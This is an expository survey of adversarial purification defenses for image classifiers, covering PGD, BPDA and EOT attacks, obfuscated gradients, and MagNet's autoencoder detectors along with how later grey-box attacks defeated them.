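# Cleaning adversarial images with autoencoders, GANs and energy-based models

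## Adversarial examples and the idea of cleaning the input

Adversarial purification is a defense for image classifiers against pictures altered to fool them. A second model, trained on ordinary images, changes each incoming picture to look more like them, and the unchanged classifier then labels the result. Since 2017, researchers have built this cleaning step from generative models such as autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and energy-based models. Many early versions seemed to work very well until attackers began to take the cleaning step into account.

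### Small changes and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) requires that the altered image x′ be close to the original x under some measure of distance, and that the classifier's label for x′ differ from the true one. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the best-known case, a photograph of a panda that the GoogLeNet classifier labels correctly. After a faint pattern is added to the pixels, the network labels the photograph a gibbon with high confidence, though a person would still see the same panda.

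Much of the work on purification uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 color photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three color values per pixel, so it can be stored as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual perturbation budget, written ε, is 8/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range.

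A budget of this kind limits the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the size of the largest change to any one value. The other common choice is the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all 3,072 changes. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, with color values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, although an ℓ2 attacker may concentrate the change on a few pixels. Both norms are substitutes for a measure of human perception, which nobody knows how to define mathematically.

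In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255 and reduced its test accuracy from 95.3% to zero.

### Projected gradient descent

The attack they used, projected gradient descent (PGD), is the standard one. It repeats a single update:

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

In this formula, f is the classifier, y is the true label, and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right answer. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each of the 3,072 values would increase the loss. The attacker keeps only the gradient's sign, moves every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss, and then applies the projection Π, which pulls any value that has left the budget or the valid color range back to the edge. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled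 to a fixed length. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single sign step of size ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main reason for trusting PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around the same image, and the runs ended at different places but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The argument applies to networks whose gradients are informative, a condition that may not hold when a purifier is placed in front of the network.

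A defense has a clean accuracy, measured on unmodified images, and a robust accuracy, measured on images that an attacker has modified within the budget. The measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained scored 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists. Many evaluations now use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, which makes results easier to compare, though they are still upper bounds.

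Perfect accuracy on attacked images isn't a sensible target, because some perturbations make the images harder for people to recognize too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a small experiment in which people looked at the attacked CIFAR-10 images that a leading robust model had got wrong. Assuming they would have labeled all the others correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%.

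### What the attacker knows

A robustness figure also depends on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and weights of both the classifier and the defense, and lacks only the random numbers that the defense will draw when it runs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows the purifier's design, training data and settings, but not its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the system's outputs, but can train a substitute network on them and attack the substitute. This can work because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Usage of these terms varies. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017) uses "blackbox" for an attacker who knows the classifier completely but lacks the parameters of the defense.

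An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense, and it is the test that matters for purification. Early evaluations often ran PGD on the bare classifier and then sent the resulting images through the purifier. Such images are made without taking the purifier into account, and Hill and colleagues describe them as relatively easy to clean.

### Adversarial training, the standard comparison

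The main rival to purification changes the classifier. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, puts an attacker inside the search:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most, which PGD approximates again for each batch of images. E is the average over the data. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the network trained this way reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy. The same architecture had 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training.

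These figures have risen considerably since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines the 186 robust models in RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. The average entry trails by 12 points.

Adversarial training also requires extra computation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) cites a training run that used 300 million distinct images for a dataset that supplies 50,000. The protection is also partly specific to the perturbations used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that networks trained only on ℓ∞ adversarial examples have limited robustness under other distance measures.

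### The data manifold

Purification is based on a hypothesis about why adversarial examples exist. A 32×32 color image consists of 3,072 numbers, and almost every way of choosing them produces static rather than a recognizable photograph. Natural images seem to occupy a thin region of the space of possible images, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space itself. The hypothesis is that normal images lie on or near the manifold and that an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off it. A classifier trained only on normal images has not learned from images off the manifold, so it may mislabel them even when they are very close to it.

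In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a generative model on clean CIFAR-10 images so that it could assign a probability to any image. They then used four different attacks to make adversarial examples against a separate classifier. The model typically gave the attacked images probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than those of clean images, although it had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

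The result supports the hypothesis, with two reservations. First, random noise of the same size also lowered an image's probability but reduced the classifier's accuracy far less, so leaving the manifold cannot fully explain a wrong label. The direction of the change also matters. Second, the attacks targeted only the classifier, so the experiment could not show whether an attacker who also targeted the generative model could find adversarial examples of normal probability.

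### Two demands on the purifier

If perturbations push images off the manifold, a model that knows where the manifold is might push them back. Write f for the original classifier and T for the cleaning step, or purifier. The defended classifier is then

f(T(x))

and T has to meet two demands. It must erase the perturbation, and it must keep the class. Each is trivial to satisfy alone. A purifier that turned every picture into the same grey square would erase all perturbations, together with everything else. One that returned its input unchanged would keep the class and the perturbation with it.

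*Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) states the requirement on T as f(T(x + δ)) = f(x), which means that T must restore the label but not the original pixels. The farther T moves an image, the more of the perturbation it is likely to remove, but the greater the risk that it turns a cat into a dog. Song and colleagues therefore cap how far their purifier may change each pixel, at a value meant to exceed the attacker's budget without greatly reducing clean accuracy. Every purifier has a similar setting, whether a distance, a number of steps or an amount of noise.

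Random noise can disrupt a perturbation, but as Meng observes, it changes normal and adversarial images indiscriminately. T needs a model of the data because a good purifier should barely change an image that is already normal. If an image is far from the manifold, a defense does better to reject it than to try to repair it. For example, a picture of a tiger given to a classifier of handwritten digits has no correct label to recover.

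Some purifiers are random, so two runs on the same image can produce different labels. Hill and colleagues therefore define the defended classifier as the average of f(T(x)) over the purifier's randomness, which they estimate from many parallel runs.

### Four ways of learning what images look like

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. Its encoder turns an image into an internal representation, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that representation. Training makes the difference between the original and the rebuilt image small. To clean an image, a defender passes it through the autoencoder and keeps the reconstruction, hoping that the network can reproduce only what normal images contain.

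A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers, the latent code z, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. After training, the images G can produce approximate the manifold. Cleaning an input means searching for the z whose image G(z) is closest to it, then classifying that image instead.

An autoregressive density model assigns a probability to every possible image. It goes through the pixels in a fixed order, row by row, and predicts each value from all the values before it:

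p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

To clean an image here is to look for a more probable one within a small distance of it.

An energy-based model also ranks images by how likely they are, using a network U(x) that assigns each image a single number, its energy. Likely images get low energy, and an image's probability is proportional to exp(−U(x)). Training lowers the energy of real images and raises that of images drawn from the model. Calculating exact probabilities is infeasible because it requires a normalizing constant summed over all possible images, but the gradient of the energy does not depend on that constant. The purifier uses Langevin dynamics, which starts from the input and takes many small steps down the energy gradient, adding a little Gaussian noise at each step. The cleaned image is therefore a random sample from near the input, and the same input can yield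 many different cleaned images.

All four learn from normal images alone, so their training largely determines what they do with a normal image but does not directly determine what they do with a perturbed one. We expect an autoencoder to map an image just off the manifold to the nearest sensible point on it, but this depends on how the network generalizes, because the training loss does not enforce it.

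### Why the approach appealed

Purification was attractive mostly for practical reasons. A purifier sits in front of the classifier and requires no retraining, so it could protect systems already in use. Hill and colleagues set out to secure "highly vulnerable pre-existing classifiers", which adversarial training cannot do without replacing them. Because the purifier learns from normal images, its designer does not have to guess which attack it will face. It also does not depend on the classifier's internals, so one purifier can serve many classifiers that work on the same kind of image, including adversarially trained ones.

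Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, repeated these advantages and added that purifiers had usually shown lower measured robustness than adversarial training, especially against adaptive attacks. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, still say that the method attracts interest because it requires no retraining. Avoiding retraining partly defers the computation, because adversarial training adds computation only during training, while a purifier that works in many steps adds it for every image it cleans.

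Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, saw another advantage in their purifier. It runs an optimization loop before classification, and they expected this to make gradient attacks difficult. But a gradient that is hard to compute hinders researchers testing the defense as much as it hinders attackers, and the adversarial examples may still exist.

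## How an attacker gets a gradient through a cleaning step

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image that the attacker submits, before the purifier changes it. The chain rule splits this gradient into two parts:

∇ₓ L(f(T(x)), y) = Jᵀg

The vector g is the gradient of the loss at the cleaned image T(x). A white-box attacker can get it as easily as for a classifier with no cleaning step, by cleaning the image, passing the result to f and differentiating. The purifier's Jacobian, J, is harder to get. It contains the derivative of each output value with respect to each input value, so for CIFAR-10 it is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix.

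### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues call gradients obfuscated when a defense's design leaves an attacker without useful ones, whether or not the designer intended this. They describe three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or points the wrong way. If a purifier rounds every color value to the nearest multiple of 32, a tiny change to the input almost never changes the output, so J is zero nearly everywhere and PGD has no direction to step in. JPEG compression has the same effect because it also rounds. Numerical instability can shatter a gradient too.

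Defenses that use random numbers when they run produce stochastic gradients. A gradient computed from a single run is correct only for that run's random numbers, and the defense will draw new ones when it classifies the attacker's image.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long computations. If a purifier applies a network many times in a row, J is the product of the Jacobians of all the steps. Over 1,500 steps, shrinking the gradient by 1% per step makes it about 3.5 million times smaller, and enlarging it by 1% per step makes it about three million times larger.

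An optimization loop, such as the search that Defense-GAN runs, produces vanishing or exploding gradients. If the loop starts from random points, its gradients are stochastic as well. A Langevin chain always has stochastic gradients, and in a long chain with enough noise they can also explode. Each of its steps has the form

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2)·∇U(xₖ) + τ·zₖ

where τ sets the step size and zₖ is fresh Gaussian noise. Hill and colleagues measured how a tiny difference between two starting images develops along such a chain. At the noise level they used for their defense, the difference grew exponentially, though that level was only just past the point where such growth begins.

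These purifiers also make it easy for a tester to compute the wrong gradient by accident. Each Langevin step contains a gradient, ∇U, so differentiating through the step requires second derivatives of U. *TARO* (2026), which tests a purifier that runs its own optimization loop, notes that the software must be set to keep these terms. If it treats ∇U as a constant, the Jacobian of every Langevin step becomes the identity matrix, and so does their product. The attack then uses g, while the tester believes it uses the exact gradient.

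### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Using g on purpose is the simplest form of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the remedy that Athalye and colleagues propose for shattered gradients. A purifier should return something close to its input, T(x) ≈ x, so they treat its Jacobian as the identity. One round of the attack has three steps:

1. Run the real purifier on the current image xₜ to get T(xₜ).
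2. Pass T(xₜ) to the classifier and compute g, the gradient of the loss at the cleaned image.
3. Apply g to the uncleaned image: xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(g)).

The general form works for any part of a defense that is hard to differentiate. The attacker finds a differentiable function that behaves roughly like that part, then uses the real part in the forward pass and the substitute only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues did this to thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They replaced the jumps from 0 to 1 with slopes for the backward pass. Accuracy at 8/255 fell to 0%, whereas the attack used by the defense's designers had left it at 50%.

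The forward pass has to use the real purifier. When the attackers used the substitute for both the forward and backward passes, the attack on PixelDefend stopped working and the one on thermometer encoding became many times weaker. BPDA also needs more iterations than ordinary PGD, because each step follows an approximate gradient.

### When the identity is good enough

A short calculation shows when identity BPDA should succeed. Suppose the attacker takes a small step αg. The cleaned image moves by about αJg, and the loss changes by about

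α · gᵀJg

The step helps whenever gᵀJg is positive. This is a weak requirement because gᵀJg is the inner product of g with the true gradient Jᵀg, so the attacker's direction only has to lie within 90 degrees of the true one. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (2019) proves a similar result for training networks whose internal values are rounded. Engineers had long ignored the rounding when computing gradients for these networks. The paper shows that, for a simple network, the resulting substitute gradient has on average a non-negative inner product with the true one, so training still reduces the loss.

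An ideal purifier would move each image to the nearest point on the data manifold. If the manifold is flat near that point, T is an orthogonal projection P, for which P = Pᵀ = P². Then gᵀPg equals the squared length of Pg, which can't be negative and is zero only when the exact gradient is zero.

Suppose images have just two values and the manifold is the horizontal axis, so that T(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0). Let the loss at a cleaned image (u₁, u₂) be 3u₁ + 4u₂, so g = (3, 4). Starting from (2, 1) with α = 0.1, BPDA moves the image to (2.3, 1.4). The purifier maps these two points to (2, 0) and (2.3, 0), so the loss rises by 0.9. A step of the same length along the exact gradient would have been entirely horizontal and raised the loss by 1.5. BPDA still makes progress, but less, because the purifier erases the vertical part of its step.

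If T rotates its input by an angle θ, then gᵀJg = ‖g‖²·cos θ. With the same g and α and a rotation of 120 degrees, the loss changes by 0.1 · 25 · (−0.5) = −1.25, so every BPDA step makes the attack worse. At 90 degrees, the steps would achieve nothing. But the rotation gives no protection, because an attacker who uses the exact gradient raises the loss by 2.5 with a step of the same length, as on the undefended classifier. A failed BPDA attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the tester knows something about J.

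The guarantee for projections doesn't extend to ℓ∞ attacks, which step along sign(g) instead of g. For a projection onto the line through (1, 2) and a gradient of (3, −1), a step along g raises the loss, but a step along its sign, (1, −1), lowers it. The calculation also assumes very small steps. For the rounding purifier above, gᵀJg is zero almost everywhere, but a real attack step can move a color value from 47 to 55, which changes its rounded value from 32 to 64. Averaged over many values, rounding behaves like the identity, which is why BPDA works on it.

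Evidence from real purifiers broadly fits this account. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared how purifiers change clean images. Blurring filters and JPEG compression stayed close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and remove it with a learned denoiser, made larger and more structured changes. They then built adversarial images against one fast diffusion purifier with a budget of 4/255 and tried them on eight other purifiers. Images made with identity BPDA fooled the classifier 78% and 82% of the time behind the two filters, 54% behind JPEG, and 16% to 64% behind the five diffusion purifiers. When they instead differentiated through the fast purifier, the range for those five rose to 58% to 91%. These figures measure how well images made for one purifier carry over to another, so attacking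 each purifier directly might give different numbers.

A learned substitute doesn't necessarily give the attacker a useful gradient. *Keep It Real*, a 2025 study of compression-based purifiers, also tried BPDA on a diffusion purifier, using a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, as the substitute. On 100 ImageNet images with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 68% before the attack and 69% after it. But the purifier was not robust. In the same study, 100 iterations of PGD reduced its estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%.

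Researchers still use identity BPDA because it takes little compute. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses it to test a new purifier whose clipping and inner optimization make exact differentiation awkward. That purifier may move an image two to three times as far as the attacker can, so gᵀJg might not stay positive in such a test.

### Expectation over Transformation

For stochastic gradients the remedy is to average. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) aims at the expected loss over the defense's random draws, and uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

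∇ₓ E[L(f(T(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(T(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(Tᵢ(x)), y)

Here Tᵢ is the purifier with its i-th set of random numbers. At every PGD step, the attacker runs the defense n times with new random numbers, computes a gradient for each run, and moves the image along the mean gradient. The random error in the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 40 runs give about a sixth of the error of a single run.

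The method began as a way to make adversarial objects that still fool a classifier when photographed. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) optimized the surface pattern of a 3D-printed turtle over random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. In 100 photographs, a standard classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. An attacker faces the same problem against a randomized defense, except that the defender chooses the transformations.

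An attacker needs to draw new random numbers at every step. One of the ICLR 2018 defenses resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Its designers attacked it with a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack had overfit to the fixed set. They used EOT to reduce accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

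If a purifier is both random and hard to differentiate, the attacker needs both methods, a combination called BPDA+EOT. The attacker cleans the image n times, computes the loss gradient gᵢ at each cleaned version and uses the mean of the gᵢ to update the uncleaned image. Hill and colleagues use BPDA+EOT but average the classifier's outputs over the n runs before computing the loss, because they define their defended classifier as an average.

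### A change of variables

When a long optimization loop makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through it. The trick is to write the attacked image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the purifier leaves alone:

T(h(z)) = h(z) for all z

The defended classifier then satisfies f(T(h(z))) = f(h(z)), so the gradient no longer has to pass through the purifier. The attacker searches for a z whose image h(z) is close to the original but mislabeled by f. Each step requires differentiating through h only once. In the two-value example, h(z) = (z, 0) works. For a purifier that projects onto the output of a GAN, the generator is the natural choice for h.

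Unlike BPDA, this attack, if it succeeds, proves that adversarial examples exist on the purifier's own manifold, so even a perfect projection would not remove them. But the attacker can use only images that h can produce, and so may need a larger perturbation. The condition must also hold for the purifier as built. Defense-GAN's search finds the nearest point only approximately, so images made this way failed against the real system, and Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA instead.

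Researchers can also compute the full product Jᵀg for a long chain. Du and colleagues do this using memory that doesn't grow with the number of steps.

### Warning signs

A designer may not notice that a defense obfuscates gradients, since a failed attack and a robust classifier produce the same high accuracy. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack should be strictly stronger, so it has probably become stuck.
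- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some images. With no limit, an attacker could simply replace the picture with one from another class.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
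- A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed one of these symptoms in its designers' own results. Accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but 67% on adversarial images made using a different network. Hill and colleagues noticed something similar in two earlier energy-based purifiers, whose designers had tested them with gradients through the whole Langevin chain. PGD on the bare classifier, which ignores the purifier, was at least as strong. Hill and colleagues suggest that the second derivatives had obfuscated the gradient.

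A defense that shows none of these symptoms may still fail. The symptoms are most useful to someone reading a paper, who can often check for several of them in the published tables without running an attack.

### The ICLR 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues tested their attacks on the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Under the conditions set by the original papers, the attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, held up to their published claims.

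The seven defenses included JPEG compression and other simple image transformations, random changes to the input, random deletion of neurons, and both generative purifiers, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. Their designers had generally reported that white-box attacks failed. Some also expected their defense to be safe because differentiating through it takes a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues reject that argument because taking ten seconds to attack instead of one doesn't make a defense more robust.

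### Attacks must fit the defense

After this result, researchers proposing new defenses began to include BPDA and EOT in their own tests. In 2017 almost no defense paper reported an adaptive attack, and by 2020 nearly all of them did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences that had been tested with adaptive attacks. Using existing techniques, they reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what had been claimed. The designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own.

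*ME-Net* is the case closest to purification. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) randomly delete pixels from an image and then fill the gaps by matrix estimation, which looks for a simple overall pattern consistent with the remaining pixels. They hoped deletion would destroy the fine structure of a perturbation and reconstruction would restore the main shapes. ME-Net uses no generative model, and its classifier trains on reconstructed images, so it can't be added to an existing classifier without retraining it.

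Yang and colleagues tested ME-Net on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 steps of identity BPDA at 8/255 and reported 40.8% robust accuracy, or 52.8% with adversarial training added. They also designed two attacks for ME-Net, but both were weaker than plain BPDA, and one left accuracy at 64.9%. An attack tailored to a defense should do better than a generic one, so Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that Yang and colleagues had not found the right attack.

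The original tests did not use EOT. They restarted the attack several times from random points, but each step still used a gradient from a single random mask. Tramèr and colleagues first repeated the BPDA attack on a version with a faster reconstruction method and measured 35% accuracy. Averaging the gradient over 40 masks at every step reduced accuracy to 15%. The adversarially trained version's accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves on the same architecture without ME-Net. The weak attack used in training probably produced poor examples to learn from.

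They then checked whether ME-Net was close to the identity, as BPDA assumes, and found that it wasn't. On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction barely changed the masked image. The condition gᵀJg > 0 explains why the attack worked anyway. Deleting pixels is an orthogonal projection, so J has ones on the diagonal for the pixels that remain and zeros elsewhere. This makes gᵀJg the sum of the squared gradient values at the remaining pixels. A sign step also works here because each remaining pixel moves in the direction that raises the loss. Averaging over many masks then gives a useful gradient for every pixel.

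The remaining 15% accuracy seems to have come from the classifier. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the cleaning step and attacked the classifier alone, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. Training on masked images had made it slightly robust, and the cleaning added little.

Another of the thirteen defenses, Mixup Inference, blends each input with other images and averages the classifier's outputs. Its designers tested it with an attack that generated several complete perturbations and averaged them, which left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in each step of the attack, using new images every time. This reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defense.

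They concluded that no single attack would have broken all thirteen and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Later work has weakened the second claim. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of published defenses and scored them on the adversarial examples they produced. In the conference version, the strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of a set of defenses that researchers had rewritten as exercises.

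## MagNet: detecting and repairing inputs with autoencoders

Three years before MagNet, Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, put an autoencoder in front of a classifier and found a weakness that later attacks on purifiers exploited. They worked with MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their attack made four classifiers mislabel almost every image.

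They then trained a denoising autoencoder to remove random noise from images, without using any adversarial examples. When they placed it before the classifiers, the error rate on adversarial images fell from nearly 100% to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

But an attacker can treat the autoencoder and the classifier as one deeper network and attack that. When Gu and Rigazio did this, the combined network was easier to fool than the classifier alone. Adding an autoencoder trained on adversarial examples reduced the average distortion needed to fool their convolutional classifier from 0.095 to 0.038 on the measure they used. They report the same problem for the denoising autoencoder. They attribute this to the autoencoder learning to reproduce pixels without information about the classes. It therefore has vulnerabilities of its own, and may amplify some small changes to its input before they reach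 the classifier.

### Detecting images that do not reconstruct well

MagNet, which Meng designed with Hao Chen, can also refuse to label an image. Each input first goes through one or more detectors, any of which can reject it. If none do, a reformer, which is the purifier T, rebuilds the image, and the unchanged classifier then labels the result. The detectors and the reformer use autoencoders trained only on normal images.

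The simpler detector measures the reconstruction error,

E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖

where AE(x) is the autoencoder's output. An autoencoder trained on digits should reproduce a new digit closely and a picture of a tiger badly, so the error serves as a rough distance from the data manifold. MagNet measures it with the ℓ2 norm or with the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute differences. Defense-GAN later used the same test with a GAN's reconstruction.

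The defender needs only normal images to set the detector's threshold. They run the autoencoder on 5,000 that were kept out of training and pick a threshold that rejects no more than a small, fixed share of them. The limit was 0.1%, or five images, on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10. A lower threshold would catch smaller perturbations but reject more normal images.

### Comparing the classifier's answers

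Some adversarial images have small reconstruction errors. To detect these, MagNet has a second detector that compares the classifier's outputs for an image x and its reconstruction AE(x). The two outputs should agree if x is normal, because AE(x) is nearly the same picture. If x is adversarial, reconstruction may alter the perturbation enough to change the classifier's output.

Write P for the class probabilities f(x) and Q for f(AE(x)). The detector computes their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

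JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½·KL(P ‖ M) + ½·KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of P(i)·log(P(i)/M(i)). The result is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they differ.

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. When one logit is far ahead, its probability is almost exactly 1, and large differences between logits no longer show up in the probabilities. MagNet therefore divides the logits by a constant greater than 1, called the temperature, before applying softmax.

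Suppose there are two classes, and the first class's logit leads by 20 before reconstruction and by 8 after it. Without a temperature, the first class's probability is 1.0000 before and 0.9997 after, and the divergence is about 0.0001. At a temperature of 10, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.69, and the divergence is about 0.028. On CIFAR-10, MagNet uses two of these detectors, with temperatures of 10 and 40. The lower temperature works better on images that only just fool the classifier, and the higher one works better on images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

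### The reformer

The reformer outputs AE(x). On CIFAR-10, its autoencoder has only three convolutional layers, each with at most three filters, and a few hundred parameters in total. It has no narrow middle layer to force it to discard information, so it could come close to copying its input. Meng added a little Gaussian noise to its training inputs, which favors smoothing over copying.

### A light and a heavy perturbation

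Meng studied MagNet most closely with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation δ by minimizing

‖δ‖₂ + c · max(logit of the true class − largest other logit, −κ)

The constant c balances the two terms, and κ is the confidence, the margin by which the wrong class's score must lead before the attack stops. Raising κ from 0, where a tie is enough, to 40 requires a larger perturbation.

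An attacker might alter a photograph of a cat at confidence 0, so that the classifier scores "dog" only slightly above "cat". The image is still close to the manifold and its reconstruction error looks normal, so it passes the first detector. The second detector may reject it if reconstruction changes the class probabilities enough. If it doesn't, the reformer smooths away part of the perturbation, enough for the classifier to label the image "cat" again.

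Now suppose the attacker uses a confidence of 100 on the same photograph. The reformer fails because so much of the perturbation remains after reconstruction that the classifier still labels the image "dog". But the altered image contains patterns that the autoencoder never learned to reproduce, so its reconstruction error is above the threshold and MagNet rejects it.

Some perturbations between these cases are too strong for the reformer to repair and too weak for the detectors to detect. Meng's CIFAR-10 results dip in this range, and Meng calls the dip a window of opportunity for the attacker, but accuracy stayed above 80% at every confidence level from 0 to 100.

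### The reported results

On normal MNIST images, MagNet lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1%. Its accuracy was above 99% against nine of ten attacks and 92.0% against the tenth, a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that changes as few pixels as possible. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on normal images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%, and accuracy under ten attacks ranged from 76.3% to 100%. Without MagNet, the three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero on both datasets.

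An adversarial image counts as a success in these accuracies if MagNet either labels it correctly or rejects it. That is why MagNet could score 100% on one set of attacked CIFAR-10 images and only 86.8% on normal ones. Some of the attacks were also very weak. Two of the MNIST attacks left the undefended classifier with 96.8% and 91.1% accuracy.

More importantly, all these attacks targeted the classifier alone and used no knowledge of MagNet, a setting Meng calls black-box.

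Meng did not claim white-box robustness. When the Carlini–Wagner attack ran through the reformer, all its adversarial examples succeeded. Meng argued that white-box attacks would be very hard to stop and proposed a grey-box defense modeled on cryptography, where an attacker may know the cipher but not the key. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random for each session or each image. To make them differ, training minimizes

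Σᵢ MSE(x, AEᵢ(x)) − α · Σᵢ MSE(AEᵢ(x), average of all the reconstructions)

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first term rewards each autoencoder for accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards it for differing from the others.

Meng tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders and α = 0.2, and removed the detectors because the standard attack could handle only one network. Accuracy was essentially zero when the attacker and the defender used the same autoencoder, above 90% when they used different ones, and about 81% with a random choice.

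That last figure mostly reflects the attacker's odds of guessing the wrong autoencoder. An attacker who targets one of eight guesses wrong seven times in eight, and seven-eighths of 92.5% is 81%. The test therefore covers only an attacker who prepares for a single autoencoder. Meng assumed that preparing for all eight at once would be infeasible.

### Attacking through copies

It turned out to be easy. Later the same year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, respected the grey-box rules by training 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender would use. They then looked for images that fooled all 32 at once, by minimizing

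‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − tⱼ, 0)

The first term keeps the perturbation small. In the second, Rⱼ is one of the attacker's own reformers, and ℓ is small when the classifier gives the reformed image the label the attacker wants. In the third, Dⱼ(x′) is a detector's score and tⱼ is its threshold, so the term is zero if the image passes and grows as the score rises above the threshold.

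They also allowed for differences between their copies and the real defense. Their detectors rejected 1% of normal images, compared with the 0.1% they attribute to MagNet, so an image that passed the copies was likely to pass the originals. They set the confidence to 1 for the same reason.

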